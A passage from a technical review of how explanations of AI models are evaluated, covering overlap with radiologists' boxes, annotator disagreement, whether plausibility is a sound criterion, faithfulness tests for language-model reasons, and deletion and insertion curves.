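Box size also limits how high an IoU can go. Suppose the radiologist's box has area *a* and the predicted box has area ρ*a*, with ρ greater than 1. The two can share at most *a*, and together they cover at least ρ*a*, so the IoU cannot exceed 1/ρ however well the predicted box is placed. The median CAM box on DenseNet-121 was 5.92 times the size of the radiologist's, which limits its IoU to 0.17, enough to pass a cut-off of 0.1 but not 0.25. The median PACE box was 1.40 times the size of the radiologist's, which allows an IoU of up to 0.71.

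Box size depends on the threshold, and the best threshold depends on how much overlap the test requires. Qiu normally kept pixels above half of each map's range. Raising the threshold to 70% for CAM shrank the median box to 2.09 times the radiologist's. The share of the 984 boxes found rose from 0.527 to 0.588 at an IoU of 0.1, but fell from 0.141 to 0.071 at an IoU of 0.5.

A difference in box size can be mistaken for a difference between methods. With the same threshold for both maps, PACE found 10.8 percentage points more boxes than CAM at an IoU of 0.1. When Qiu adjusted the thresholds to make the boxes about equal in size, the lead shrank to 5.0 points. On CheXlocalize, PACE was 5.6 points behind CAM with a shared threshold and 1.3 points ahead with matched sizes, though that lead was not statistically significant.

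When the pixels above the threshold form several separate regions, an evaluator also needs a rule for drawing one box. Qiu normally drew it around the largest region, but also tried the region containing the map's highest point and a single box around all the regions. The choice changed the results by about 2 percentage points for CAM and 1 for Grad-CAM. PACE fell from 0.636 to 0.420 with the highest-point rule, and scored below both older maps under either alternative. Across thirteen kinds of map, the choice of rule changed the results more when the regions were more scattered (rank correlation 0.90). Most of the thirteen were variations on the same few maps, so the correlation may not hold more widely.

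Papers rarely state this rule, so comparing two published scores may mean comparing two ways of drawing boxes. PACE's lead needs particular caution because ChestX-ray14 has no separate boxes for tuning, and Qiu chose the method's settings on the same 984 boxes used to score it. The position-control results for CAM and Grad-CAM do not have this problem, since Qiu did not design either method.

### Good overlap from a map that ignores the classifier

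Qiu also scored the second ingredient of PACE on its own, a map that shows only how unusual each patch looks. The map takes nothing from the classifier, so it would be the same whatever the classifier predicted. It scored 0.504 at an IoU of 0.1, between CAM at 0.484 and Grad-CAM at 0.533. Two other such maps, from differently trained networks, scored only 0.323 and 0.141. Still, the first result shows that a map can match radiologists' marks about as well as a standard explanation does while containing no information about the model it is supposed to explain.

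To measure faithfulness, Qiu divided each X-ray into a 16-by-16 grid, covered one cell at a time with the image's average brightness, and recorded how much the classifier's score changed. A faithful map should give high values to the cells that changed the score most when covered. On DenseNet-121, the rank correlation between the map and these changes was 0.223 for CAM, 0.205 for Grad-CAM and 0.154 for PACE. The order was the same on the other two classifiers and on CheXlocalize. PACE was the least faithful of the three, although it had the best overlap at the lenient cut-off on ChestX-ray14.

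The result makes sense, because PACE multiplies the classifier's evidence by something the classifier never used. It is weaker evidence for a general ranking of the maps, because all the correlations are low and covering parts of an image is a removal test, which can be unreliable. When Qiu tried a different removal test, the order of the three maps varied between classifiers.

Overlap can also be too strict a measure, as it was for maps that marked only the edges of an enlarged heart. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) acknowledges the same problem in photographs, where a classifier may need only an animal's face but the outline covers its whole body.

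### When annotators disagree about the words

For text, annotators often disagree about the marks used to score explanations. Muscato and colleagues measure agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On HateXplain, the English collection that crowd workers marked, alpha was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words. Two experts marked a Portuguese collection of about 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, and their alpha was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the words.

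Muscato and colleagues call a label or rationale "hard" when it is decided by majority vote. A soft label records how the annotators split, for example 0.67 offensive and 0.33 normal, and a soft rationale gives each word a weight rather than a yes or no. They trained hate-speech classifiers on both hard and soft versions. One was the system by Eilertsen and colleagues, which learns to put its attention weights on the words people highlighted.

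| Training data | Accuracy on majority label | Distance from annotators' split (lower is better) | Token F1 | IoU-F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, hard | 0.696 | 0.180 | 0.651 | 0.539 | 0.753 |
| English, soft | 0.684 | 0.120 | 0.681 | 0.530 | 0.798 |
| Portuguese, hard | 0.904 | 0.061 | 0.745 | 0.716 | 0.831 |
| Portuguese, soft | 0.909 | 0.048 | 0.655 | 0.429 | 0.814 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer representations generally improve both classification and explanations. The table supports this better for labels than for words. Soft training brought the predictions closer to the split among annotators in both languages. Agreement on words improved slightly on two of three measures in English but fell on all three in Portuguese, where the experts had disagreed less. They used a single random seed, so the small differences may be noise.

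In another system retrained on the English data, one form of soft training raised token F1 from 0.504 to 0.552 but lowered AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.435. An evaluator who reported only token F1 would call the change an improvement, while one who reported only AUPRC would call it a serious loss.

People agree even less when they judge finished explanations. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, asked six neurosurgeons to rate how closely heatmaps for brain-tumour scans matched their clinical judgment. Alpha between the doctors was only 0.16. Their average ratings correlated at 0.26 with IoU and at 0.43 with the share of the heatmap inside the tumour. IoU is therefore a poor guide even to how plausible doctors find a heatmap, at least for these scans.

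### Should plausibility be a criterion at all?

Agreement with human marks is nevertheless a common way to evaluate explanations. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), by the same three researchers, cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than any of the other eleven criteria. Jin and colleagues argue that no one should use plausibility to choose or train explanation methods.

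Agreement with human marks can mislead when a model is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a wolf classifier that relied on snow, so a faithful explanation of it would score close to zero against a person's outline of the animal. A method that highlighted the animal's face would score well and hide the fault. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the problem to people making the marks without reference to the model.

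Jin and colleagues examine six reasons for valuing plausibility. The most natural is that plausible explanations are easier to understand. Jin and colleagues accept this, but argue that an explanation can be understandable without being plausible. Their example is a classifier that recognises a bee by the flower it sits on. A heatmap over part of the flower leaves the reader unsure what the classifier is using as evidence. Adding a sentence that names the flower as the evidence makes the reasoning clear, even though nobody would accept a flower as proof of a bee.

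*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) takes the opposite view, that explanations must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes a stronger claim, that plausibility is necessary for every purpose of explanation. The bee example counts against both claims, and so do cases where an absurd explanation leads a developer to discover that a model relies on a shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility in their framework for a more modest reason: it makes explanations easier to interpret and accept. Easier interpretation is still a benefit despite the objection, but easier acceptance is a benefit only when the model warrants it.

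Some of this disagreement comes from definitions. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines plausibility as agreement with the user's understanding of how the model works, not of the task. By that definition, an explanation that highlights the snow would be plausible to a developer who already suspected that the model relied on it.

Another reason to value plausibility is that it seems to make a model more transparent. Jin and colleagues reply that an evaluator computes plausibility from the explanation and the human marks, and faithfulness from the explanation and the model, so the two scores are independent once the explanation is fixed. That is correct for a single explanation but does not rule out a correlation across many. If most models relied on the evidence that people mark, plausible explanations would usually be faithful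 too. Plausibility would then be a rough indicator of faithfulness, except for models that relied on something else, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to find.

### Trust and wrong answers

Plausible explanations may also build trust. Jin and colleagues argue that plausibility can increase users' trust in one answer while damaging their trust in the whole system. They call a plausible explanation of a wrong answer misleading, and expect users who discover such explanations to lose confidence in everything else the system tells them.

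They also show mathematically why trust alone does not help a doctor and a model work together. Suppose the model is right on 80% of scans and the doctor on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. If the doctor accepts 90% of the model's answers, whether right or wrong, and uses their own answer for the rest, the pair is right 79% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7). This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it cannot exceed the better one. If the doctor instead accepts 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones, the pair is right about 87% of the time. Explanations can therefore make the pair better than either alone only if they look less convincing when the model is wrong.

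Jin and colleagues support the claim that plausibility affects acceptance by reanalysing a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with the help of a model and its heatmaps. The doctors rated each heatmap's plausibility from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not. The association remained after Jin and colleagues adjusted for how easy each scan was. But the doctors had made an initial judgment before they saw the heatmap, and may have rated it higher when the model agreed with them. It is therefore less certain that plausibility influenced acceptance than that the two are associated.

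Another reason to value plausible explanations would be that they came mainly with correct answers, in which case it would matter less that they persuade people. People usually take a good argument as a sign that its conclusion is true. In 2022, Jin and colleagues tested whether a plausible heatmap is likewise a sign of a correct prediction, using 16 heatmap methods. For 12 of them, plausibility scores differed significantly between right and wrong predictions, but the two sets of scores overlapped so much that a doctor could hardly have used them to spot an error.

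Choosing the most plausible method can also produce more misleading explanations. Among the 16 methods, those with higher average plausibility also had a larger share of misleading explanations. This is almost inevitable when plausibility barely depends on whether the answer is right, because making all explanations more plausible includes those for wrong answers. The methods also differed in faithfulness, and Jin and colleagues say they do not know whether the pattern would hold among highly faithful methods.

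### The model or the explanation method?

The remaining two reasons concern what human marks can measure. Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a telescope or an MRI scanner, whose purpose is to show what is there. They argue that a person's reasoning therefore cannot be the standard for judging a model's explanations, even though people judge each other's explanations against what they know.

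Advocates also say a plausible explanation suggests that the model has learned the features people use. Jin and colleagues accept that training a model to match human marks may improve the model, but this doesn't improve the explanation method. If researchers keep the model fixed and switch to a method with a higher score, the model has learned nothing new.

An experiment with chest X-rays shows how far the model alone can change the score. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) used Grad-CAM on several versions of one network. The hit rate was 0.11 for the original network, 0.58 after retraining it one way and 0.03 after retraining it another way. All three versions classified the X-rays about equally well, with AUCs of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.83. A benchmark that reported only the hit rates could have made Grad-CAM look good or useless, depending on the version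 it used.

Human marks may not be the best way to improve a model either. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) used 87,252 pathology reports to train models to identify where a cancer began. Adding 96,679 passages that specialists had highlighted as evidence raised the accuracy of their simpler model from 0.885 to 0.888. Adding the same number of whole reports instead raised it to 0.903. The passages averaged only 14 words, far shorter than the reports, so this does not show that highlights are useless for their length. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports when accuracy is the goal.

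### Where human marks are still useful

Jin and colleagues still accept plausibility as a step towards measuring usefulness. The aim is for an explanation's plausibility to vary with the quality of the model's answer, not to be as high as possible. An evaluator could check, for example, how strongly plausibility correlates with whether the answer is right. In their earlier work on brain tumours, this correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4 for the 16 methods.

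Human marks can also help find shortcuts. Wienholt and colleagues describe a network that sometimes detected pneumonia from the small "L" or "R" marker on an X-ray, and networks for COVID-19 that relied on similar markers or on the edges of the image. A faithful map of such a network would fall outside the radiologist's outline, and a computer could flag the mismatch in thousands of images. But a faulty explanation method can also cause a mismatch, as Palikhe and colleagues note, so the evaluator needs separate evidence of faithfulness before blaming the network. If the map is faithful, low overlap is a warning about the model, and the explanation shouldn't be marked down for it. Jin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which heatmaps did poorly at diagnosing why models fail on new data.

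The case for overlap is strongest when the goal is to locate something. A doctor looking for a nodule can use a map that points to it, whether or not the classifier used that region. Researchers in weakly supervised segmentation work on this problem, training models to outline objects when only labels are available. Human outlines are a suitable answer key for this purpose, provided that evaluators use position controls and report box sizes. Wienholt and colleagues warn against treating the result as an explanation, because a method that correctly outlines fluid around the lungs explains the classifier badly if the classifier relied on something else.

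Qiu makes the same distinction, recommending PACE for finding the region and CAM for learning why the model made its prediction. Doctors may not make this distinction. The neurosurgeons Jin and colleagues observed in 2022 tended to assume that a heatmap was completely faithful, and accepted or rejected the model's suggestion according to how plausible the heatmap looked. A hospital that displays a map like PACE beside a diagnosis would need to tell doctors that the map shows where the finding may be, not why the model reported it.

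## How are explanations written in words scored?

A model may write that a film review is positive "because the reviewer admires the acting". This explanation highlights no words, so evaluators can't compare it with the words a person marked. Instead, they usually compare it with a reason that a person wrote for the same answer. They score the match with formulas designed for related tasks, such as BLEU for machine translation, ROUGE for summaries and CIDEr for image captions.

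### Counting shared words

BLEU computes what share of the model's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the human sentence. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the model's sentence is shorter than the human one. ROUGE-L, one of several ROUGE scores, finds the longest series of words that both sentences contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and computes F1 from its length. CIDEr gives more weight to runs of words that are rare in the dataset, so matching "surfboard" counts for more than matching "the". METEOR, another translation score, also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word.

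Suppose a person wrote "the reviewer thinks the acting is better than the plot", and two models give these reasons:

| Model's reason | Meaning | Single-word F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the reviewer thinks the plot is better than the acting | opposite | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| the performances outshine the story | same | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |

The reversed reason contains the same ten words as the human one. It shares 8 of 9 two-word runs, 4 of 8 three-word runs and 2 of 7 four-word runs, which gives a BLEU score of 0.60. The correct paraphrase shares only the word "the" with the human reason.

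Embedding scores are meant to count paraphrases as matches. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, then matches words across the two sentences by the cosine similarity of their lists. "Performances" can then match "acting". But the reversed reason would probably still score well, because nearly every word in it has a close match.

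### Do these scores agree with people?

*e-ViL* (2021) introduced a benchmark for models that answer questions about images and give reasons for their answers. Crowd workers judged whether each reason justified the answer, and their replies (yes, weak yes, weak no or no) became scores from 1 to 0. *e-ViL* also reports the rank correlation between these ratings and automatic scores for 3,566 reasons written by four models.

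The reasons came from three datasets. VQA-X has everyday questions about photographs. In e-SNLI-VE, a model decides whether a sentence is true of a photograph. Its human reasons come from e-SNLI, an earlier dataset about pairs of sentences. VCR has questions about film scenes, and answering them requires common sense.

| Score | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 | 0.293 |
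| METEOR | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.288 |
| CIDEr | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.093 | 0.245 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 | 0.238 |
| BLEU (up to four words) | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 | 0.216 |

The scores did best on VQA-X, where the reasons are simplest. If the answer is "surfing", most people will write something about riding a wave. The scores did worst on VCR, where people can justify the same answer in many ways. For example, they might say a woman is happy because she is smiling or because her team has just scored, and these reasons share hardly any words. Some of the human reasons were also poor. Raters answered "no" or "weak no" for 17% of those in e-SNLI-VE, so a model could lose points for differing from a bad reason.

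Embedding scores can also miss invented details. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), one model gave reasons that included information found in neither the image nor the sentence, but its METEOR and BERTScore results did not reflect this.

The models in *e-ViL* produced much weaker writing than current ones, so the exact correlations may not hold today. Even if these scores correlated perfectly with the human ratings, they would measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because the raters judged only whether a reason justified the answer. In 2026, Sun still reports automatic scores, along with human ratings and a separate test of faithfulness.

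### Inserting a word that changes the answer

The faithfulness test Sun uses comes from Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They insert a word or short phrase into the input and run the model again. If the answer changes but the new reason does not mention the insertion, they count the reason as unfaithful. If the answer stays the same, the test is inconclusive.

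In one of their examples, the input describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the model has to decide whether "A tall person in a suit" is true of him. It answers that the text does not give enough information to tell. When they add "blue" before "suit", the model answers that the new sentence contradicts the text. Its explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which does not mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

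For one of their models, on e-SNLI, Atanasova and colleagues found an insertion that changed the answer in 67.3% of the test examples. In 55.0% of those cases, or 37.0% of all examples, they found a reason that left out the inserted text. The highest share of all examples on any dataset was 59.0%. These figures depend on the number and quality of the insertions tried, so they do not estimate how often reasons are unfaithful in general. An insertion may also change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues think this is rare, and that the reason should mention the insertion anyway.

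A reason can also pass the test by repeating the whole input, since it then always mentions the inserted word. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) fixes this with the Correlational Counterfactual Test, which includes insertions that made little difference and computes the correlation between how far each insertion shifted the model's probabilities and whether the reason mentioned the inserted word. Repeating the whole input earns no credit, because the reason then mentions every inserted word, whether or not it mattered.

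Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, applied these tests to 75 language models, with 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets. In one case, a model had to decide whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors. At first it was 99.8% confident that the text did not settle the question. With "greyish" inserted before "building", it became 93.8% confident that he was outdoors, but its new explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

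They also found that the correlation favours short reasons, because random insertions rarely change the answer. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of a large Qwen model. Suppose 14 of 1,000 inserted words change a model's answer. Long reasons mention 12 of those 14 words and 400 of the other 986, while short reasons mention 6 and 40. If the test records only whether the answer changed, the correlation is 0.11 for the long reasons and 0.22 for the short ones. The short reasons score twice as high, although they leave out 8 of the 14 words that changed the answer.

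Siegel and colleagues therefore propose F-AUROC, which treats the reason as a classifier that picks out the important words. They ask the model for reasons of several lengths. For each length, they plot the share of important insertions that the reasons mention against the share of unimportant ones, then measure the area under the curve. As with the AUC for gaze maps, a score of 0.5 is chance level. In the example, the long reasons alone would score 0.73 and the short ones 0.69, which reverses the order.

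All these versions check only whether a word appears. *The Probabilities Also Matter* acknowledges that a synonym counts as a missing word and that an illogical reason passes if it mentions the right words. The inserted words can also make sentences odd. Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate how natural the sentences were and kept only the top 5%, because even the top 20% included many that were highly unnatural.

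### Comparing what influenced the answer and the reason

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) proposes CC-SHAP, a measure that doesn't require inserting words. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer. It then estimates how much each input word contributed to every word of the reason, and averages these contributions across the reason. The score is the cosine similarity between the two rescaled lists of contributions, and ranges from −1 to 1.

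The model that relied on the shortcut "throughout" to rate the film review might give the reason "the reviewer admires the acting". Suppose "throughout", "acting" and "superb" contributed 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the answer, but 0, 0.6 and 0.4 to the reason. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions is 0.17, which suggests that the model based its reason on different evidence from its answer.

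Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 language models. On e-SNLI, the scores for reasons written after the answer ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, and models trained for chat usually did better than their base versions. They later found even less consistency in models that also process images, because the image contributed more to the reason than to the answer.

Earlier tests, run on the same models for comparison, gave widely different results. On e-SNLI, the share of the smaller Llama 2 model's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, always passed some tests and always failed others, because editing its input rarely changed its answer.

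Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model could produce consistent answers and reasons through separate internal processes. They consider it necessary, but not sufficient, for a faithful reason that the input words contribute similarly to the answer and the reason. Even this may not be necessary, since a model might need several other input words to write a clear sentence about the one word that decided its answer.

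### Predicting the answers to changed questions

An explanation can also be scored by whether it helps a reader predict how the model will answer other questions, which researchers call counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" because "all birds can fly". A reader would then expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

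To measure it, Chen and colleagues have a language model write related questions for each reason. People then decide which answer, if any, the reason implies for each question. Precision is the share of implied answers that match the actual answers of the model being explained. A second score, generality, is higher when a reason implies answers to more varied questions.

GPT-4's reasons had a precision of 81% to 84% on yes-or-no questions that require background facts. As a check, Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. They also asked people to rate how plausible the reasons were. These ratings had a correlation of only about 0.02 with precision, although the raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38. Training a model to write reasons that people find plausible may therefore do little to make its behaviour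 predictable.

High precision is hard to interpret without knowing how well a reader would have done without the reason. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement. They divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

One study used 7,000 pairs of real cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Using real cases avoided the unnatural sentences that random insertions produce. Five language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the reason given for the first answer. If the reason raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is one third, because accuracy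 rose by 10 of a possible 30 percentage points.

Reasons improved predictions for all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with normalised gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The worst reasons led all five predictors to the wrong answer, in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, on the principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women.

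A gain does not prove that a reason describes the particular model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors reasons from a different model that had chosen the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with a model's own reasons and 31.7% with the substitutes. This advantage was statistically significant in all five families, and they take it as evidence of self-knowledge. But the substitutes produced about nine tenths of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was not specific to the model. Perhaps capable models weigh features in similar ways, in which case a substitute could also describe the model fairly accurately.

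A model can also explain its answer by rewriting the input so that the answer should change. To test the explanation, researchers run the model on the rewritten input and check whether the answer changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), success rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size (rank correlation 0.87). Siegel and colleagues also found that larger models did better on insertion tests, but Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues found one in the Qwen 3 family but not among commercial models, and suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability.

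### Language models as judges

Most of these predictions come from language models because human readers are slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues tested whether models can stand in for people by measuring agreement on which answer a reason implied. They used Cohen's kappa, another agreement score, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the yes-or-no questions, kappa was 0.486 between GPT-4 and people, close to the 0.504 among people, but only 0.339 between GPT-3 and people.

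Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to changed questions, with and without seeing the reasons it gave. With the reasons, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% (14 more correct predictions out of 700). Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants changed a correct guess to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail in the reason.

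Judge models seemed to benefit far more from reasons than people did. Across all the reasons tested, the average gain was about 31 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips. Hong and Roth conclude that reasons help both people and models, but the human gain is small enough to be due to chance. Part of the judges' gain may come from the set-up, which let a judge decline to predict when it had too little information. Without reasons, the weaker judge scored 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, worse than guessing, so reasons may have made it answer more often as well as more accurately.

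Chen and colleagues' result is consistent with this. Their annotators had passed an exam and were deciding what a reason implied, which is a narrower task than guessing how a model will behave. Good agreement on that task doesn't show that a judge can replace ordinary readers.

Judges may be more reliable for ranking types of explanation. In a later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question on the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

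| Explanation given to the judge | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution result, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Fluent wording did not make an explanation more useful to the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 also judged the Llama 3 explanations, step-by-step reasoning again came first and quoted sentences were again the best form of attribution, but the gain from reasoning fell to 17.9 points. The ranking may depend on the task, because step-by-step reasoning had no advantage over reasons written afterwards in the study with human readers. Reasoning about a passage also tends to restate facts that help with other questions about it. Llama 3's reasoning added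 18.2 points on average even when the judge was predicting the other two models.

A strong judge may not need an explanation to predict how a model will behave. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of unexpected behaviour, most of it from responses to real users' prompts. For example, the model Gemma 3 misread a short computer program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether such a change would alter the behaviour, once from the conversation alone and once with tools that describe a model's internal activity in words.

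None of the three tools improved the judge's predictions, and the result was the same with judges from OpenAI and Google. The descriptions usually mentioned both the changed feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, Karvonen and colleagues found that only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect came with an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour.

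## How do removal tests measure faithfulness?

A removal test takes away the words or pixels that an explanation marks, runs the model again and records the change in its output. If those words or pixels drove the original output, removing them should change it. The test needs no human annotations. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. An explanation that highlights the road should do well on a removal test, even if it overlaps little or not at all with a box around the car.

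### Deleting the rationale, or keeping only the rationale

DeYoung and colleagues defined two removal scores that are now common in text research. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability the model assigns to its predicted class for the full text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale. The class stays the same throughout.

Comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)

Sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone)

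High comprehensiveness means the model's confidence fell when the rationale was removed. Low sufficiency means its confidence did not fall much when it was given only the rationale. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a more sufficient rationale gets a lower score.

The model in our running example gives the film review a score of 0.90, mostly because of the word "throughout". Deleting Explanation B, "the acting is superb", leaves "The plot is thin but throughout". Suppose the model still scores this 0.85 but scores "the acting is superb" alone only 0.35. Deleting Explanation C, "throughout", leaves a readable, favourable review, but the score falls to 0.30, while "throughout" alone scores 0.85.

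| Explanation | Token F1 with the person's words | Score after deletion | Comprehensiveness | Score for the rationale alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: thin, acting, superb | 0.57 | 0.92 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B: the acting is superb | 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| C: throughout | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

B fails both removal tests even though it matched the person's words exactly, while C passes both after scoring zero on every overlap measure. A has negative comprehensiveness because deleting "thin", a criticism, makes the model slightly more confident. DeYoung and colleagues note that a negative value would be odd if the deleted words were the reason for the prediction.

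Comprehensiveness and sufficiency detect different faults. Suppose the review had contained another shortcut word, and either word was enough for a high score. Deleting "throughout" would then change the score little, and keeping only "throughout" would still give a high score. C would have good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because it left out the other shortcut word.

Both scores also depend on the length of the rationale. A rationale that selects the whole review has a sufficiency of 0, since keeping it removes nothing, and its comprehensiveness is the drop from the full text to an empty one. A fair comparison needs rationales of similar length, or a test at several lengths. C has one word and B has four, so length does not explain C's lead.

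### Removal curves for images

Testing at several lengths began with images. An early version flipped single pixels in black-and-white pictures, and Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended it to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They used the attribution map to rank regions of 9 by 9 pixels, then replaced the pixels in each region with random values, one region at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. They recorded the classifier's score after each replacement and stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image.

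Their summary score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If *x*ₖ is the image after *k* removals and *L* is the number of removals, then for one image:

AOPC = [1 / (*L* + 1)] × Σ (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ₖ)), summed from *k* = 0 to *L*

AOPC averages the drop in the model's score over all images. If a map ranks the decisive regions first, the score falls early, so a higher AOPC is better.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections and removed regions in random order as a control. The best maps for all three collections came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which some of the team had helped invent. It divides the class score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. The gradient maps that Simonyan and colleagues introduced did worse than random order on one collection of scenes. With the same classifier, the maps initially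 did better than random order on another collection, which was more similar to the classifier's training images.

All the methods beat random order by much less on photographs of scenes than on photographs of objects. Samek and colleagues explain that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so removing any part of it weakens the prediction somewhat.

Petsiuk and colleagues continued the removal until nothing of the image was left, and added the opposite test, in which pixels return to an empty image in order of importance. They call the two tests deletion and insertion. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the scores as averages over all *N* pixels:

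Deletion AUC = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*(image without its top *k* pixels), summed from *k* = 1 to *N*

Insertion AUC = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*(image with only its top *k* pixels), summed from *k* = 1 to *N*

AUC again stands for area under the curve, but this curve plots the model's score against the share of pixels removed or added, so an AUC of 0.5 does not mean chance performance. A lower deletion AUC and a higher insertion AUC are better. Petsiuk and colleagues filled deleted pixels with a constant value and started insertion from a blurred copy of the image. Such replacement values can affect the scores.

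### A curve with four patches

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to treat snow as the sign of a wolf. A similar classifier might give a photograph of a husky a score of 0.80 for "wolf". An evaluator divides the photograph into four patches: snow on the left, snow on the right, the animal's body and its head. One map, the snow map, ranks them in that order, and another, the animal map, ranks them in reverse. The scores below are invented.

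| Patches removed | Snow map | Animal map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| AOPC (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The snow map does better on both scores. AOPC is the starting score minus the average of the whole curve, so the two scores always rank maps identically when they cover the same steps on the same image, even though lower is better on one and higher is better on the other. For the snow map, the five values average 0.29, so its AOPC is 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51.

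Insertion starts from the empty image. Adding patches in the snow map's order gives 0.36, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.80, an average of 0.66. These values appear in reverse order on the animal map's deletion curve, because an image that shows only the two snow patches is the same whether the evaluator added the snow or removed the animal, if both tests use the same filling. The animal map's insertion AUC is 0.35.

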